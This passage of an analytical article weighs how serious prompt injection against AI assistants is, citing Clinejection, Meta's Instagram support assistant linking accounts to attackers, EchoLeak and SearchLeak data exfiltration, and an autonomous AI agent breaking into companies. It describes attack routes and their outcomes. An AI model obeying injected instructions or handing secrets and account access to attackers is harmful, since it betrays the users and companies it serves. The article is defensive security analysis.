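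Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the attack to an unknown actor who used the flaw Khan had found. Khan tested only a copy of the project, according to a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The attacker probably stole the key through injection, but this is not certain, because Cline describes how the key could have been taken but does not identify the hostile report used to take it. If the attacker did use injection, they probably had the key before Cline removed the agent, and so held it for at least a week before using it.

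Meta had an AI support assistant that helped people regain access to locked Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker asks the assistant to link somebody else's account to a new email address. The assistant sends a code to that address, which lets the attacker reset the password. The attack did not work on accounts with two-factor login. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta said the AI tool worked as intended and blamed separate code that failed to check whether the address belonged to the account.

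If Meta is right, the assistant had no rule to break, so this was a confused deputy problem rather than a jailbreak. The design error is the same as letting an HR bot read every salary. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, reports that Meta notified at least 20,225 people. Meta told Nebraska that some account owners may have made the resets themselves, so the number who lost data could be lower.

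| Evidence | Examples | Publicly known victims |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory result | Forcepoint's email summariser, Back-Reveal | None, by design |
| Flaw shown in a live product | EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ReLeak, Rovo, Superhuman | None |
| Attempt in the wild | Pages found by Google, Forcepoint and Unit 42 | None |
| Confirmed loss, probably through injection | Cline's publishing key | Cline, and users who installed the altered version |
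| Confirmed account takeovers, probably without injection | Meta's support assistant | Up to about 20,000 account holders |

### The argument that the danger is overstated

This record offers considerable support to those who doubt the threat is serious. Researchers have found many flaws in major products, and vendors have fixed most of them without a known victim. If thieves commonly used such flaws, some of the many companies with AI assistants would surely have noticed. Thieves also have easier ways to get data. Proofpoint suspects that criminals haven't moved to attacking AI systems because deceiving people still works so well.

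The claim about known victims is true, but how much it shows depends on who could have detected one. For the Gemini calendar flaw, NHIMG, a site about the security of machine identities, reports that nobody had seen exploitation in the wild. Researchers who find a flaw can say only that they know of no victims, because they can't see other customers' data. The vendor can search its own logs, but only if it kept the right ones and knows what the attack looks like. A vendor that keeps a promise not to store prompts will lack some of that evidence.

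Cline says nobody accessed user data, based on an audit that compared its published releases with the source code and accounted for every change. The audit is strong evidence of what the thief published, but only indirect evidence of whether the thief read user data. Meta is more cautious, saying it is "unaware" of what personal information, if any, the attackers accessed, although they could have opened private messages.

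A simple calculation shows how much silence can prove. Suppose N thefts have taken place, and each independently has a chance q of becoming public. The chance that none has become public is

(1 − q)^N

If each theft had a 5% chance of becoming public, the chance that none would become public is 60% for ten thefts and about 5% for 60. If each had only a 1% chance, it would take about 300 thefts to make complete silence that unlikely. These chances of a theft becoming public are invented, and nobody has measured the real one. Still, the lack of publicly known victims is good evidence against thousands of thefts but poor evidence against a few dozen.

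There are reasons to think q is low. The Copilot attacks were hard for customers to notice because they used the employee's own permissions and often sent the data out through Microsoft's servers. A company that later learned a contract had been stolen might blame an employee or a stolen password, and the theft would not be counted as prompt injection.

Whether a theft becomes known also depends on how the thief uses the data. Extortionists have to contact their victims, so their thefts tend to come out. But someone who reads an acquisition contract so they can buy shares before the deal is announced has good reason to keep the theft secret.

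The sceptic's claim that harm would be noticed is more plausible for conspicuous attacks. Hijackers had been abusing Meta's assistant since about 17 April, according to a filing cited in This Week in Security, but Meta discovered it only on 31 May. By then, instructions were circulating on Telegram and attackers had defaced the Obama White House's Instagram account. Meta took about six weeks to detect this mass abuse, even though a hijacked account is much easier to notice than a copied email.

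A test with fake secrets shows that undetected theft can last longer. According to Faisal's *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (2026), the researcher HD Moore put nearly two million of them into prompts sent to AI services from July to November 2026. Each secret went to only one provider, so any attempt to use it revealed who had leaked it. Three providers had been breached without knowing it. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) adds that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers, removed 125 endpoints from its list of endpoints that promise not to keep data.

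### Easier routes and falling costs

Moore's experiment weakens the argument that companies would have noticed thefts, but it supports the argument that thieves have easier routes, because whoever stole those prompts took them directly from the hosting companies. Often a thief would not need to break in. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the AI platform 302.ai left 17.6 million files in exposed storage, including more than 144,000 chat logs. Nobody has confirmed that a malicious visitor found the files. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* describes a retailer whose AI chat system exposed millions of customer interactions to the public.

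So the sceptic is probably right about why injection has been rare. Whether it stays rare depends on how much work attacks take, and Google expects that to fall as attackers automate them with AI agents. Cato's researchers had already used agents to find ways around Copilot's defences.

But AI also makes ordinary break-ins easier. *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026) describes one case from August. In December, *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that an AI agent had tried to get cloud credentials from the AI search company Perplexity, which blocked it, and that related attacks had succeeded at two other companies. If AI halves the effort needed for both injection and break-ins, a thief who preferred break-ins has no new reason to switch to injection.

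Injection differs in how its cost is spread. Finding a method that works on a widely used product is expensive, but using it again costs almost nothing. If F is the cost of finding it, c the cost of each use and n the number of targets, the cost per target is

F / n + c

If F were $50,000 and c were $1 (both invented values), the cost per target would be $5,001 for ten targets and $6 for 10,000. A kit that sells for $150 a month also spreads F over its buyers, if it works. A fix by the AI tool's vendor limits n, because it can block the method for every target at once. Injection therefore pays best for an attacker who can use it widely before anyone reports it, or who wants a single secret worth far more than $50,000, as an acquisition contract could easily be.

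The sceptic's argument fairly describes the past two years for an average company, but it is less reassuring for a company with a few very valuable secrets.

### Why severity scores disagree

Headlines often give a flaw's severity score, usually from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). This scale runs from 0 to 10 and rates how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much damage that could do, regardless of how many victims there have been.

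Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports three severity ratings for SearchLeak. Varonis, which found the flaw, called it critical. Microsoft scored it 6.5, or medium, because the victim had to click a link. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, or high, because it judged that the attack needed no action from the victim.

That single disagreement can explain the whole gap between the two numbers. For a flaw that exposes data without changing anything, CVSS version 3.1 adds an impact of 3.595 to a measure of how easy the attack is, then rounds up to one decimal place. Ease is 3.887 if the victim does nothing and 2.835 if the victim must act:

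3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5

3.595 + 2.835 = 6.430, which rounds up to 6.5

Microsoft's choice fits SearchLeak better because the attack needed a click, though getting a user to click on a real Microsoft address is not much of an obstacle.

Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists two severity scores for EchoLeak, which needed no click: 9.3 and 7.5. The lower score is for a flaw that exposes confidential data within one system. The score rises to 8.6 if the damage extends beyond the flawed component to another system, and to 9.3 if the attacker can also alter a little data. It is a matter of judgement whether Copilot and the mailbox it searches are one system or two, and the scoring standard was written before anyone sold such assistants.

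Unit 42 rates the severity of a web injection by the attacker's intent, so a clumsy attempt to delete files counts as critical even if no model would obey it. Payments to researchers don't necessarily match severity ratings. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic raised its severity rating of one flaw in a coding agent from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid the finder $100.

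These scores don't reflect what a particular company has connected to its AI tool. EchoLeak would have mattered far more in the analyst's mailbox than in one that held nothing confidential.

### Repairs on the vendor's servers

Intruder's entry labels EchoLeak as a flaw in an "exclusively hosted service", meaning the faulty software ran only on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft could therefore fix it for everyone at once, and no company stayed exposed because its administrators were slow to install an update. Attackers often keep exploiting flaws in software that runs on customers' own machines for years after a fix is released.

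Customers also have less information to check afterwards. A developer who used Cline could tell from the version number whether they had the altered release, and could remove OpenClaw. A Copilot customer has no version number to check, can't compare the product before and after a repair, and may not have logs showing whether anyone used the flaw before the repair. The customer also can't tell how thorough the repair was. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak in June 2026, but Cato was still able to get data out through Bing after the fix.

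Customers sometimes don't learn that there was a flaw. According to The Next Web, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft paid researchers for finding flaws in their coding agents but issued no public advisories. Before a flaw is fixed, a vendor can have a decent reason to wait, since publishing it would help attackers. After the fix, vendors who stay silent mainly keep customers from knowing they should check their own records for a theft.

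When a vendor says that a flaw affected nobody, customers can ask which logs it searched, how far back they went, and whether the attack would have shown up in them. The vendor's assurance is strong evidence if it searched complete logs from the whole period and would have recognised the attack, but little evidence if it received no complaints and didn't check further.
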